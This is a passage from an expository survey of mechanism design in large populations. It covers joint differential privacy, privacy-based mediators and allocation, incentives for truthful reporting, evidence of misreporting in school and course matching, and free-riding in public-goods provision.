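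Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, proposed a weaker condition, *joint differential privacy*. When one agent changes her report, the joint distribution of what all the *other* agents receive may change by a factor of at most *e*^ε, plus a small allowance, δ. What she herself receives can depend on her report in any way. Giving everybody the drink she asks for meets this condition with ε = 0. The condition still gives strong privacy, because even if everyone else pooled what they had received, they would learn little about Ann's report.

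Joint differential privacy alone does not make honesty nearly optimal. A rule that offers two drinks and gives each agent the one she did not ask for satisfies it with ε = 0, yet every agent does better by lying. In Azevedo and Budish's terms, the condition limits what an agent can gain by changing the aggregate, but it does not limit envy. The designer has to remove envy separately, by giving each agent something close to the best she could have, given what the others get.

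A competitive market does the same for a price-taker, but she may be wrong to believe that she can't move the prices. Joint differential privacy guarantees that the corresponding belief is nearly correct.

### A mediator that can only advise

Kearns and colleagues apply this idea to a *mediator*, which asks players for their types and recommends an action to each. It has less power than most mechanisms because it can't make payments, enforce its advice or compel anyone to take part. A navigation app is a rough example.

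Their example shows why a large population is not enough to limit each agent's influence. Everybody chooses between the beach and the mountains, and *p* is the share of people at the beach. A beach lover gets 10*p* at the beach and 5(1 − *p*) in the mountains. A mountain lover gets 5*p* at the beach and 10(1 − *p*) in the mountains. There is an equilibrium in which everybody goes to the beach and another in which everybody goes to the mountains. Suppose a perverse mediator sends everyone to the beach if beach lovers are in the minority, and to the mountains otherwise.

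With 501 mountain lovers and 500 beach lovers, everyone goes to the beach, and each mountain lover gets 5. If one mountain lover opts out, the mediator counts 500 of each and sends the others to the mountains, where she follows them and gets 10. A single report can therefore change where a thousand other people go, even though one person's trip hardly affects anybody else's payoff.

Random noise removes most of this incentive. Suppose the mediator draws a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 100 and adds it to the difference between the two counts before deciding. Opting out then changes the chance of a trip to the mountains by only half a percentage point, and the mountain lover gains 0.025 instead of 5.

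The general theorem uses *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws a recommendation for each player at random and no player can expect to gain by departing from hers if the others follow theirs. In an α-approximate correlated equilibrium, no player can expect to gain more than α by departing. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the mediator computes an α-approximate correlated equilibrium of the game defined by the players' true types, under joint differential privacy with parameters ε and δ. Kearns and colleagues prove that opting in and following the advice is then an (ε + δ + α)-approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium, whatever the players believe about one another's types.

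To see why, suppose that Ann opts out and picks an action for herself. If the others still got the same advice, she would gain at most α, because the advice was an approximate equilibrium. Her absence can change the others' advice, but joint differential privacy limits her gain from that change to ε + δ.

The mediator must still compute an equilibrium without letting any one player's type affect the result much. To do this, it simulates the game over many rounds. In each round it calculates how well each action would have done for each player, adds noise to these figures, and shifts each simulated player towards the actions that seem to do better. Such learning rules are known to lead to approximate correlated equilibria, and Kearns and colleagues show that they still do so with the noise added.

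This works only if the game has low strategic sensitivity. If one player's action changes any other player's payoff by at most 1/*n* and each player has *k* actions, the total error is about *k*^(3/4)/*n*^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier and longer version of the paper, Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2013), shows that for a fixed ε, no algorithm with joint differential privacy can compute equilibria of all such games to an accuracy much better than 1/√*n*.

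The theorem is more general than Azevedo and Budish's in that it makes no assumption about how types arise and allows far more possible types than players. But it assumes that the mediator can verify the type of any player who uses it, so players can refuse to use the mediator but cannot lie to it. A navigation device, for example, can detect where a car is, though not necessarily where the driver wants to go.

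*Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013) removes this assumption for games such as choosing a route, where delays depend on how many people use each road. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) combines the two results and strengthens them by making good behaviour an approximate equilibrium ex post, for every possible list of types. A mediator that can't verify types needs to compute an approximate Nash equilibrium rather than a correlated one. Each player's recommended action is then nearly the best reply to what the others actually do, so any extra information she might get from a false report is of little use to her.

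The mediator for routes simulates drivers who take turns switching to their best route, given noisy counts of the traffic on each road. After a driver switches, many others have to move before she would want to switch again. So no driver changes the counts very often, and modest noise is enough to hide her effect on them. The noisy counts act like prices, since each driver gets nearly the best route at the current counts and hardly affects them herself.

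These mediators find an approximate equilibrium, but the designer does not control which one. An outcome in which everybody went to the mountains would satisfy the theorem even if most people preferred the beach. Kearns and colleagues also show that a mediator with strong guarantees about total welfare would be computationally infeasible in general.

### Allocating scarce goods

Private goods are harder to allocate because an item one buyer takes is unavailable to the others. Hsu and colleagues consider *k* kinds of goods, with *s* identical copies of each, and *n* buyers who each want one item and value it between 0 and 1. Their algorithm simulates an auction in which prices start at zero and buyers bid for their favourite good at the current prices. A good's price rises by one step after it receives roughly *s* bids. The algorithm adds noise to its bid counts and publishes the resulting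 prices. Each buyer can then work out which good she gets from the prices and her own values.

If a public signal is differentially private, and each agent's allotment depends only on that signal and her own information, the whole allocation satisfies joint differential privacy. Hsu and colleagues call this the *billboard lemma*. Prices are useful here because they can serve as the public signal, coordinating a whole market while revealing very little about anyone in it. The algorithm also stops while a small share of the buyers still want to bid, which limits how often each buyer bids and so reduces the noise the counts need.

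The allocation comes within α*n* of the greatest possible total value if *s* is at least about 1/(α³ε), times a factor that grows only with logarithms of *n* and *k*. The number of copies of each good therefore matters much more than the number of buyers. But the proof's constants are so large that guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 per buyer, with ten kinds of goods and ε = 1, takes hundreds of billions of copies of each good. The problem is trivial when there is at least one copy of every good per buyer, so the guarantee is useful only if there are more buyers than copies. The algorithm may do better than its guarantee in markets of realistic size, but the theorem is evidence only about what is possible in principle.

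Hsu and colleagues also prove that some abundance is necessary. Suppose there is one flat, which Ben values at 0.5 and Ann values at either 0 or 1. Ben should get it only if Ann doesn't want it. But with ε = 0.05, Ben's chance of getting it can differ by at most 2.5 percentage points between the two cases, so the allocation must often be wrong in at least one of them. In a city with a million such pairs, the same problem arises for every pair. No algorithm with joint differential privacy can make the loss per buyer vanish if the number of copies of each good stays fixed.

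The prices in this algorithm only coordinate the matching, and nobody pays them. Hsu and colleagues therefore don't claim that honesty is optimal. A buyer who pays nothing may well exaggerate her values to outlast the other bidders. If buyers had to pay, one who received nearly her favourite good at the final prices would gain little from a false report that barely changed those prices.

Later work varies what the agents know and who decides. *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (2025) uses joint differential privacy to get approximate truthfulness when agents compute a solution among themselves. In *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026), users may make their own allocation decisions and randomise the information they share with one another. An algorithm that is private in this local sense also satisfies joint differential privacy when a central allocator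 runs it, so removing the trusted centre can't improve the best possible performance. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) drops the usual assumption that agents' valuations are known in advance and compares ways of learning them, a problem that arises when governments target aid.

In *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026), each person's private information is a location, so a changed report alters all of that person's matching costs together. Nissim and colleagues had already found that when the exponential mechanism chooses where to put public facilities, a resident who misstates her location gains at most 2ε times the distance between the true and reported locations. The exponential mechanism is still in use, for example in *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026), which uses it for a problem with buyers and sellers.

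### Sensitive objectives and very large choices

The exponential mechanism needs an objective that no single report can change much. Revenue from selling one painting doesn't meet this requirement. If 10,000 bidders all value the painting at 0, a price of 1 earns nothing, but it earns 1 if one bidder's value rises to 1. The sensitivity *d* then equals *n*, and the exponent shrinks to ε*F*/2. With ε = 0.05, the best price is at most 2.5% more likely to be chosen than the worst, so the seller chooses almost uniformly at random.

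Such cases may be rare. Nissim and colleagues point out that if bidders' values are spread evenly, one bidder typically changes the maximum revenue by only about 1/*n*. They suggest that adjusting the noise to the data might work, but leave the question open.

Goods in unlimited supply, such as software, are easier to handle. If prices are at most 1, one buyer changes the average revenue at a given price by at most 1/*n*. But McSherry and Talwar warn that a slight change in the price can still reduce revenue from the maximum to zero. If every buyer values a program at 0.50, for example, a price of 0.51 sells no copies. A seller who calculated the best price and added noise to it could easily earn nothing. The exponential mechanism avoids this because it scores each price by its own revenue and gives 0.51 a very low weight.

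The limit on the loss depends on the number of alternatives only through its logarithm, so it rises slowly as the list grows. Suppose the town of a million, with ε = 0.01, has to decide which of 20 projects to fund. There are over a million possible combinations, yet the limit rises only from 0.004 to 0.009.

The limit becomes useless when the number of alternatives grows faster than exponentially with the population, as it does in matching. There are about 10^35,659 ways to assign 10,000 people to 10,000 jobs. With ε = 0.05, the formula then limits the average loss only to something over 600, although nobody can lose more than 1. Nissim and colleagues note that their error may also not vanish in auctions that sell half as many units as there are bidders. The algorithm of Hsu and colleagues avoids this problem when there are many copies of each good, because it only has to find one price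 for each kind of good instead of choosing directly among all possible assignments.

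## Does a negligible gain from lying make agents truthful?

Premise 4 of the large-numbers argument is that agents report truthfully when they have almost nothing to gain by lying. The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School relied on this premise when it introduced Course Match, its version of approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. MBA students rate course sections from 0 to 100, and the system buys each student the best schedule she can afford at the prices it sets. "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)," Wharton told them in a 2013 training manual that Azevedo and Budish quote. It concluded that their best strategy was to take the prices as given and report their true preferences. Wharton also assured students in its *Course Match User Manual v1.4* (2014) that nobody could get ahead by playing strategically.

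The administration had worried that students could easily manipulate the previous system, an auction. According to Azevedo and Budish, the administration did not mind that honesty is only approximately optimal under Course Match.

### Why agents might not bother to lie

Schummer (2004), *Almost-Dominant Strategy Implementation*, builds a theory on the same premise, and the working paper, Schummer (1999), gives several reasons to believe it. An agent who reports truthfully only needs to know what she wants. To find a profitable lie, she may have to go to the trouble of gathering information about the others, and working out the best lie may also take effort. She may also value honesty for its own sake, so that a small gain doesn't make up for the guilt. There is no reason for these deterrents to weaken as the market grows, but the gain from lying shrinks, so in a large enough market lying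 should stop being worthwhile.

Schummer also works out what a designer can achieve by relying on this premise. Two agents divide one unit of each of two goods, and each agent's utility is a weighted average of the amounts she gets. If the rule must be efficient and exactly strategy-proof, one agent always gets everything. If agents won't lie for a gain they value at no more than an extra tenth of a unit of the first good, an efficient rule can give the other agent an average utility of 0.18, where 1 is the utility of having everything. If agents also ignore gains worth no more than a tenth of a unit of the second good, the figure rises to 0.34.

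Schummer emphasises that the set of possible allocations expands abruptly as soon as the designer gives up exact strategy-proofness. Average utility, however, improves gradually. If agents ignore only gains worth up to a hundredth of a unit of the first good, the rule that gave the second agent 0.18 gives her about 0.03.

Wharton's advice also depends on whether 1,600 students are enough, which can't be determined from a theorem about sufficiently large markets. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) tests a newer algorithm for the same kind of mechanism on data from three business schools. A search program raised or lowered a student's ratings, one course at a time, and kept the changes that helped her. At two of the schools, it found almost no lies that would help a student. At the third, which had about 500 students,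 it found 20 who could gain an average of 7.4% by lying, without knowing exactly what the others would report. Under the Harvard draft, 117 students there could have gained an average of 20.7%.

With one of these lies, a student can gain while barely affecting prices. Ann and Ben both want the last place in a popular course, and the algorithm may adjust their budgets slightly to make demand match supply. Ben claims that his second choice is a cheap course that other students have already filled. If he lost the popular course, he would now take a place in the cheap one and overfill it, so the algorithm adjusts the budgets to give him the popular course. After the researchers restricted such adjustments, their search found at most one student per school who could gain, and by no more than 0.04%.

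Students who want to be honest may still report inaccurately. *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2022) describes an experiment that tested Course Match before Wharton adopted it. Subjects reported their preferences well enough for the mechanism to reduce envy, but their mistakes meaningfully harmed its performance. Subjects found it harder to express how much they preferred one course to another than to say which they preferred.

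### When every report is nearly as good as the truth

The effort of lying encourages honesty only if telling the truth takes less effort. Suppose the town choosing among ten library sites uses the exponential mechanism, so a resident can gain at most 2ε by lying and, by the same inequality, lose at most 2ε. A resident who rates the sites at random or copies her neighbour loses almost nothing and avoids the trouble of visiting them, so near-indifference explains careless reports just as well as honest ones.

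Nissim and colleagues go further with an example in which lying is strictly better than honesty, but only slightly. A seller has an unlimited supply of a digital good. Each of *n* buyers values it at either 0.5 + μ or 1 + μ, where μ is between 0 and 0.5. The seller must set a price of 0.5 or 1 and wants to maximize average revenue per buyer. She asks the buyers for their values and chooses the price with the exponential mechanism, so the price that would earn more if the reports were true is more likely to be chosen.

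A price of 0.5 earns 0.5 per buyer, because everyone buys. A price of 1 earns, per buyer, the share of buyers with the high value. Each low report therefore makes the low price more likely. Every buyer prefers the low price, since it saves a high-value buyer 0.5 and lets a low-value buyer get the good. Reporting the low value is thus every buyer's best strategy, whatever the others report. If all the buyers have the high value but report the low one, the price will almost certainly be 0.5, and the seller will earn half of what she could have.

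Suppose μ is 0.25, ε is 0.1 and there are 1,000 buyers. A single lie lowers the expected price by at most about 0.006, which happens when the reports are evenly split. If everyone else has the high value and reports it, the lie is worth less than a trillionth. But when all 1,000 buyers lie, each of them pays 0.5 less.

The costs of information and computation don't discourage this lie, since a buyer needs to know nothing about the others to see that a low report is best. A dislike of lying could. A buyer whose guilt costs her as much as 0.01 would report honestly, and if the seller chose a smaller ε, less guilt would be enough. Premise 4 is therefore on firmer ground when it rests on a taste for honesty than when it rests on the difficulty of lying. (The lies in this example reduce the seller's revenue but not efficiency, because everybody who values the good still gets it.)

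The effect of many small lies depends on their direction. If *n* agents each shift the aggregate by 1/*n* in the same direction, the total shift is 1, however large *n* is. Suppose 10,000 residents each misstate their rating of a library site by 0.1. If they are as likely to overstate it as to understate it, the average typically moves by about 0.001. If they all overstate it, the average moves by 0.1, which is easily enough to decide which site is chosen. Buyers who face one seller all want a low price, so their lies don't cancel.

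A limit on what each agent can gain from lying therefore doesn't limit the total damage. The damage is limited only if the lies themselves are small, as they were in the exchange economy, where Ann ended up with too much of a good if she overstated her taste for it. Lying doesn't hurt the buyer of the digital good in this way. Her report affects only the price, and she can still buy at whatever price results, so her best lie is the biggest one available in a market of any size.

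### Giving honesty a strict advantage

One reply to these objections is to drop premise 4 and work out what agents report in equilibrium. Theorists did this for double auctions, where misreports shrink like 1/*m*. The answer may be unwelcome, since in the pricing example an exact analysis only confirms that everybody lies.

Nissim and colleagues instead change the mechanism so that agents lose something by lying. They run the exponential mechanism with probability 1 − *q* and a *commitment mechanism* with a small probability *q*. The commitment mechanism picks an alternative at random, regardless of the reports, and then makes each agent take the action that would be best for the type she reported. In the pricing example, the seller would toss a coin to set the price. Buyers who reported the high value would have to buy at either price, and those who reported the low value could buy only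 at 0.5. A high-value buyer who lied would miss a purchase worth μ to her whenever the coin set the price at 1.

Whether this deters lying depends on two more numbers.

- The *gap*, γ, measures how much a lie can hurt. For each type and each false report, find the alternative at which acting on the false report costs the agent most. The smallest of these losses, over all types and false reports, is γ.
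- The commitment mechanism has to pick such a revealing alternative often enough. Let *p* be the lowest probability it gives to any of the alternatives needed to tell types apart.

An agent who lies can't gain under the commitment mechanism, because her report doesn't affect which alternative it picks, and she loses at least γ with probability at least *p*. The lottery therefore costs her at least *qp*γ. Under the exponential mechanism, she gains less than 2ε. Honesty is strictly best, whatever the others report, if

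*q* · *p* · γ ≥ 2ε.

Suppose again that μ is 0.25. A high-value buyer who reports the low value loses 0.25 when the price is 1. A low-value buyer who reports the high value also loses 0.25, because she pays 1 for something worth 0.75 to her. So γ is 0.25 and *p* is 1/2.

The designer pays for this incentive by sometimes making a random choice. The smallest *q* that satisfies the condition is 2ε/(*p*γ), and a random choice loses at most 1, since the objective lies between 0 and 1. Adding the exponential mechanism's own expected loss gives a total of at most

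2ε/(*p*γ) + (4*d*/(*n*ε)) ln(*n*ε|*S*|/(2*d*)),

where *d* is the sensitivity of the objective and |*S*| the number of alternatives. A larger ε raises the first term and lowers the second. If ε is of order √(ln *n*/*n*), both terms are of that order too. The chance of a random choice and the total loss then both go to zero as the population grows.

These bounds can be very loose. In the pricing example with 10,000 buyers, Nissim and colleagues' formula limits the loss to 0.45 per buyer, which is hardly better than letting everyone lie. With a million buyers, the limit is 0.06. The formula applies to every mechanism of this kind, but in the example we can calculate the gain from lying directly. With 1,000 buyers and ε = 0.1, it is at most 0.00625. Setting *q* to 5% is enough to deter lying, because 0.05 × 1/2 × 0.25 is also 0.00625. If all the buyers have the high value, the seller then earns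 about 0.99 per buyer instead of 0.50.

The commitment mechanism works only when combined with a limit on influence. In another of Nissim and colleagues' examples, buyers value the good at either 1/*n* or 1 + μ, the price is either 1/*n* or 1, and the seller usually sets the best price given the reports. When everyone else reports 1/*n*, a high-value buyer who tells the truth raises the price from 1/*n* to 1. The small chance that lying makes the buyer miss a purchase can't outweigh that increase. Everyone reporting 1/*n* is therefore an equilibrium, and the seller earns almost nothing even if all the buyers have the high value.

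The designer also has to be able to enforce the commitment. Nissim and colleagues argue that mechanisms enforce commitments more often than economists acknowledge, since taxpayers and winning bidders have to pay whether or not they still like the outcome. An education authority that decides where to build schools can also assign each child to the best school for her reported address. A software company would find it harder to turn away a customer willing to pay, because she can open a second account or ask a friend to buy for her.

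If the town builds a single library, residents have no further choice for the mechanism to restrict. With two libraries, it could restrict each resident to the one nearer her reported home. The theorem requires that, for any two types, their best actions differ under at least one alternative.

It also requires a finite number of types. If residents can live anywhere along a street, the guaranteed loss from misstating a location grows with the square of the misstatement, while the limit on the gain grows in proportion to the misstatement. Small lies may therefore still benefit a resident, as they did Ann. Nissim and colleagues show that residents in this case report almost truthfully, and that the total error shrinks more slowly, on the order of (ln *n*)/*n*^(1/3).

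This lottery gives a strict maximiser a reason to be honest, but it gives a much weaker one to somebody who ignores small amounts. In the example with 1,000 buyers, a high-value buyer who lies loses at most about 0.006 on balance, and the loss shrinks along with *q* as the population grows. If she wouldn't bother to lie for a gain of that size, she may not bother to be honest to avoid the loss. The designer can raise *q* until the loss is noticeable, but then has to make random choices more often.

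### What people report when honesty is optimal

Small incentives are not the only problem, because some people misreport their preferences even under mechanisms where lying can never help. Deferred acceptance, the school assignment procedure described earlier, is such a mechanism for the applicants. Israeli universities adopted a version of it in 2014 for graduate programmes in psychology. Some programmes offer places both with and without funding, and applicants rank the two separately. The funding is prestigious and comes with no conditions, so nobody should prefer an unfunded place to a funded one at the same programme.

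Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that could reveal such a choice. In 137 of them, or 19.5%, the applicant ranked an unfunded place above the funded place in the same programme or left out the funded one. The applicants were well educated and making an important decision, and the organisers had told them in many ways that honesty was best. The true rate of misreporting may be higher, because this method can't detect someone who hides her favourite programme. The published version, *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* (2021), reports surveys that suggest other kinds of misreporting are common too.

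Laboratory subjects report truthfully less often. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), only 29% submitted their complete true ranking under deferred acceptance, compared with 28% under the manipulable Boston mechanism. Hassidim and colleagues suspect that people misreport because they misunderstand the rules. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) casts some doubt on that explanation, at least in the laboratory. About 88% of its subjects passed a quiz on the mechanism they faced, yet many still misreported, and parents did so about as often as students. However, misreports that affected the outcome were significantly rarer under deferred acceptance than under the other mechanisms.

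Many misreports in practice are also harmless. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) explains that an applicant can leave out a school that would never admit her and still get the same place. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) cites evidence that Chilean university applicants do this even when they have room left on their lists. *Strategic 'Mistakes'* (Artemov, Che and He, 2017) found that a non-negligible share of applicants to Australian colleges made choices that could not benefit them, but that most of these choices did not affect the result.

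Some of these mistakes are expensive, though. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of Hungarian applicants passed up a free chance at a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices, or between one and two per hundred applicants, affected the outcome, at an average cost of 6,600 dollars. The mistake seems to be more common where its expected cost is lower. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024) supports this with further Hungarian evidence that applicants make it more often when a place with a waiver becomes harder to get.

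Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a description of behaviour, since people lie even when they have nothing to gain. A weaker premise fits the evidence better: people avoid misreports that would harm them a lot more reliably than those that would harm them only a little. That is enough for some mechanisms. Artemov, Che and He (2023), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, assume only that applicants' reports become nearly optimal as the market grows. Under deferred acceptance, almost all applicants may then misreport, but the outcome must still be arbitrarily close to the stable matching that honest reports would produce. The digital-good seller has no such protection, because a buyer never loses much by reporting a low value, and enough low reports change the price.

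Even when misreports leave the matching intact, they mislead anyone who uses the submitted lists as data. If few applicants rank a school, it may be unpopular, or most of them may have thought they had no chance of getting in. Artemov and colleagues show that preference estimates are inaccurate if researchers assume applicants were truthful, and recommend assuming only that the final matching is stable.

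## Public goods, where negligible influence produces free-riding

A *public good*, such as a park or clean air, serves everybody at once. A buyer in a large market hardly affects the price, so she has little reason to lie about what she wants. A resident asked to help pay for a park has just as little effect on whether the town builds it, but this gives her a reason to claim she doesn't want it. Nissim and colleagues observe that economists use the same lack of influence to prove efficiency in markets and inefficiency with public goods.

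### The impossibility theorem

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a group making a yes-or-no decision that requires every member's agreement. They prove that if each member's value is private and independent of the others', the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that a yes is efficient. The Coase theorem, by contrast, holds that bargaining will lead such a group to the efficient outcome.

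The model has *n* people and a project whose cost rises in proportion to *n*. A mechanism asks people for their values, then decides whether to go ahead and how much each person pays. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, writes out the constraints:

- Honest reporting is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.
- Nobody who knows her own value expects to lose by taking part.
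- On average, the payments cover the cost.

The participation constraint gives everyone a veto. The budget constraint rules out outside money, and Norman notes that the same projects can go ahead whether payments must cover the cost every time or only on average. In Norman's version of the theorem, the project fails in a large population whenever the cost per head exceeds the average of the lowest values people might have. If anyone might place no value on the project, it fails at any cost per head above zero. The result also holds when the group can choose the size of the project.

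Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, reached a similar conclusion about a harmful project. A firm wants to build a polluting plant and must compensate the residents. Each resident can veto the plant, and only she knows how much the pollution would hurt her. Suppose the harm to each resident is either 0 or 1 dollar, with equal chance, and the plant would earn 60 cents per resident. The plant is worth building, since the average harm is 50 cents. But a resident who would suffer no harm can claim a dollar of harm, and her claim hardly affects whether the firm builds. The firm therefore has to pay each resident about a dollar, which is more than the 60 cents per resident that the plant would earn.

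### Why nobody pays

Suppose Ann values the park at *v*. Let *Q*(*v*) be the probability that the town builds it if she reports *v*, and *T*(*v*) her expected payment. Someone who doesn't want the park will not agree to pay for it, so *T*(0) is at most zero. Ann could pretend to be such a person, and honesty must be at least as good for her:

*vQ*(*v*) − *T*(*v*) ≥ *vQ*(0) − *T*(0).

Rearranging, and using the fact that *T*(0) is at most zero, gives

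*T*(*v*) ≤ *v*[*Q*(*v*) − *Q*(0)].

Ann therefore pays at most her value for the park times the amount her report changes the probability of getting it. That amount can't exceed her influence.

Suppose a town has 10,000 people, each of whom values the park at either $0 or $1 with equal probability. The park costs 40 cents per head, or $4,000, and is worth about $5,000 to the residents. Under any rule, average influence is at most about 0.008, the figure for majority voting. Residents who want the park therefore pay at most 0.8 cents on average, and the others pay nothing, so the town collects at most 0.4 cents per head on average. Since it needs 40 cents per head whenever it builds, it can build with probability at most 1%.

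Even that is far too generous, because no rule can both collect this much and build only when the town can afford to. Let *S* be the number of people who want the park minus the number who don't. The calculation showing that majority rule is the worst case for influence also implies that expected revenue is at most the average of *S*, counting only the cases in which the town builds. To cover the cost, *S* must average at least 4,000 in those cases, so typically at least 7,000 residents must want the park. But *S* is usually within a few hundred of zero.

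| Residents | Cost | Most the town can collect on average | Chance that the park is worth its cost | Highest possible chance of building it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.80 | $0.50 | 75% | 63% |
| 10 | $4 | $1.23 | 83% | 24% |
| 100 | $40 | $3.98 | 98% | 0.007% |
| 10,000 | $4,000 | $40 | almost 100% | below 10⁻³⁵⁰ |

As the town grows, it becomes nearly certain that the park is worth building, but the chance of building it approaches zero. The efficient rule is to build if at least 4,000 residents want the park, but one resident's report would then almost never change the decision, so the town would collect practically nothing. Requiring 5,000 instead would give each resident more influence. The town would then collect $40 on average, but it would build the park half the time, at an average cost of $2,000. Xi and Xie (2021) describe the same tradeoff in *Strength in Numbers*, in which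 building more often brings the decision closer to efficiency but makes people less willing to pay.

### How general the result is

A cleverer scheme, such as matching donations or refunding pledges if the total falls short, is unlikely to do much better for a town, because Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's bound covers every mechanism and every set of strategies, subject to the conditions on independence and noise given earlier. They illustrate it with people who weigh the private cost of contributing to a public good against their influence on the outcome. Suppose contributing costs a dollar and the good is worth 50 dollars to each person. Contributing is then worthwhile only for someone who raises the chance of success by at least two percentage points. If each person's contribution is as uncertain as a coin flip, at most about 1,600 people can have that much influence, however large the population.

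The free-riding result depends on residents being uncertain about one another's preferences. If everybody knew which 5,000 residents wanted the park, the town could ask each of them for 80 cents and build only if all paid. Each would be decisive, like the shareholders in the takeover bid, so all of them paying would be an equilibrium.

For provision to fail, the cost must also rise fast enough with the population. Xi and Xie show that the most a town can collect grows like √*n*. If the cost grows faster than that, the probability of provision goes to zero. If it grows more slowly, they construct strategy-proof mechanisms that cover the cost in large populations and are asymptotically efficient. Suppose the park costs $10 in total, however many people use it. The town can build it about 95% of the time with 10,000 residents and 99.7% of the time with a million. Norman, following earlier work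 by Martin Hellwig, explains that the contribution needed from each person falls like 1/*n*, while the chance of being pivotal can fall as slowly as 1/√*n*.

In the park example, the town could still build in the unlikely event that 90% of residents wanted the park. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) finds that even then, the park can be very unlikely to be built when the designer doesn't rely on a probability distribution. The paper considers a firm that compares mechanisms by their lowest possible profit, then by their second-lowest, and so on. Honesty must be optimal whatever the others report, and nobody may lose by taking part. If 90 of 100 residents want the park, the firm's chosen mechanism builds it with a probability of at most 0.6%. That limit shrinks exponentially as the town grows.

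The independence assumption is easier to challenge. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, points out that scientific findings about a pollutant are likely to affect everybody's opinion of it at once. Pesendorfer shows that if residents' harms are correlated, efficiency is possible in large populations, even if the mechanism is never allowed to take money from residents. In the simplest version, the mechanism pays compensation only if every resident reports harm. An unharmed resident thinks it so unlikely that all the others will report harm that she has almost nothing to gain by claiming it herself.

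The payments are unrealistic, however. Suppose there are 10,000 residents, the share who are harmed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the plant would again earn 60 cents per head. A harmed resident sees a 1 in 5,000 chance that everyone else is harmed too, while an unharmed resident sees a 1 in 50 million chance. To offset a harmed resident's expected loss of 36 cents, the mechanism must pay her about $1,800 if everybody reports harm. These payments would total $18 million, while the plant would earn only $6,000 if it operated, and it wouldn't operate in that case. When the plant does operate, the people it harms get nothing. Pesendorfer also considers a budget that must balance every time, and finds that the probability of going ahead then stays above zero in large populations.

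### What a private good does differently

Suppose the town sells sandwiches instead. Each costs 40 cents to make, and residents again value one at 0 or 1 dollar. The town can charge 40 cents and let people decide whether to buy. If Ann claims not to want a sandwich, she saves 40 cents but goes without something she values at a dollar. If she claims not to want the park, she saves her contribution, and her claim almost certainly doesn't change whether the park is built.

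Ann's influence on the aggregate is negligible in both cases, so premise 1 of the large-numbers argument holds. Premise 2, that a lie benefits the liar only by changing the aggregate, fails. In the earlier terms, Ann envies residents who report that they don't want the park, because they pay less for the same park. The town can remove that envy by charging everybody the same, but residents who don't want the park would then refuse to take part unless the charge were zero.

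### Making everyone pay

A government can ignore such refusals. Suppose the town builds the park if at least 40% of residents vote yes, and then taxes every resident 40 cents. Someone who wants the park gains 60 cents if the town builds it, and someone who doesn't loses 40 cents, so neither has any reason to vote dishonestly. The town builds the park exactly when it is worth its cost, and the budget always balances. Norman notes that John Ledyard and Thomas Palfrey showed more generally that simple voting schemes can be asymptotically efficient when people share costs equally.

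If the tax is compulsory, premise 2 holds again, because the tax no longer depends on what a resident reports. But about 5,000 people then pay 40 cents each for a park they don't want. They would have accepted this arrangement before they learned their own values, when each expected to gain 10 cents.

A yes-or-no vote on a park doesn't show how much people want it. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, points out that if a town has many residents whose values are independent, and it knows the distribution of those values, it hardly needs to ask them, because the average value is almost certain to be close to what it expects. Asking matters when a common shock, such as a change in fashion, moves everybody's values together. Hellwig extends d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's efficient, budget-balancing mechanism to this case, but it still works only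 if people can't opt out once they know their values.

That mechanism also depends on what people believe about one another. Hellwig shows that in a continuum with equal cost sharing, residents can report their values honestly whatever they believe about the others. But they are indifferent between reports, and groups can still gain by lying. If everybody who values the park at more than 40 cents claims to value it at ten dollars, the town may build a park that isn't worth its cost. Hellwig notes that if a mechanism must also prevent groups from gaining this way, full efficiency may be impossible even in a large population.

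### Keeping out those who don't pay

The town could instead fence the park and charge for admission. At 85 cents each, it needs 4,706 visitors to cover the $4,000 cost, and it is almost certain to get them. Everybody who wants to use the park can, and nobody else has to pay. Exclusion restores premise 2 without compulsion, because Ann can no longer gain by hiding her interest if doing so keeps her outside.

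This works perfectly only because the people outside the fence don't want to come in. Suppose instead that residents' values for the park are spread evenly between 0 and 1 dollar, and the park costs 20 cents per resident. The lowest fee that covers the cost is about 28 cents, so about 28% of residents stay out, although letting them in would cost nothing. Excluding them wastes about 13% of the possible gains, however large the town is. Premise 5 then fails, because the mechanism is inefficient even though everyone is honest.

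Norman shows that in a large population with voluntary participation, a fixed fee comes close to the best possible mechanism, and honesty is optimal whatever the others report. The fee may vary with observable characteristics, such as age, if they help predict how much people value the good. A profit-maximising owner would make almost the same decision about whether to build but would charge too much. In the example, she would set the fee at 50 cents, which would exclude half the residents and lose about 42% of the possible gains.

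Norman proves that, when people who don't pay can be excluded, the probability of provision goes to one if the maximum fee revenue exceeds the cost, and to zero if it falls short. With evenly spread values, no fee raises more than 25 cents per head. If the park costs 40 cents per head, the town can't finance it through admission fees, even though residents value it at an average of 50 cents. A compulsory tax could pay for it.

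## When agents know things that matter to others

The results so far assume private values. When values are interdependent, a trader with a tiny share of the goods can still change the price substantially, because her report affects what everyone else thinks the goods are worth.

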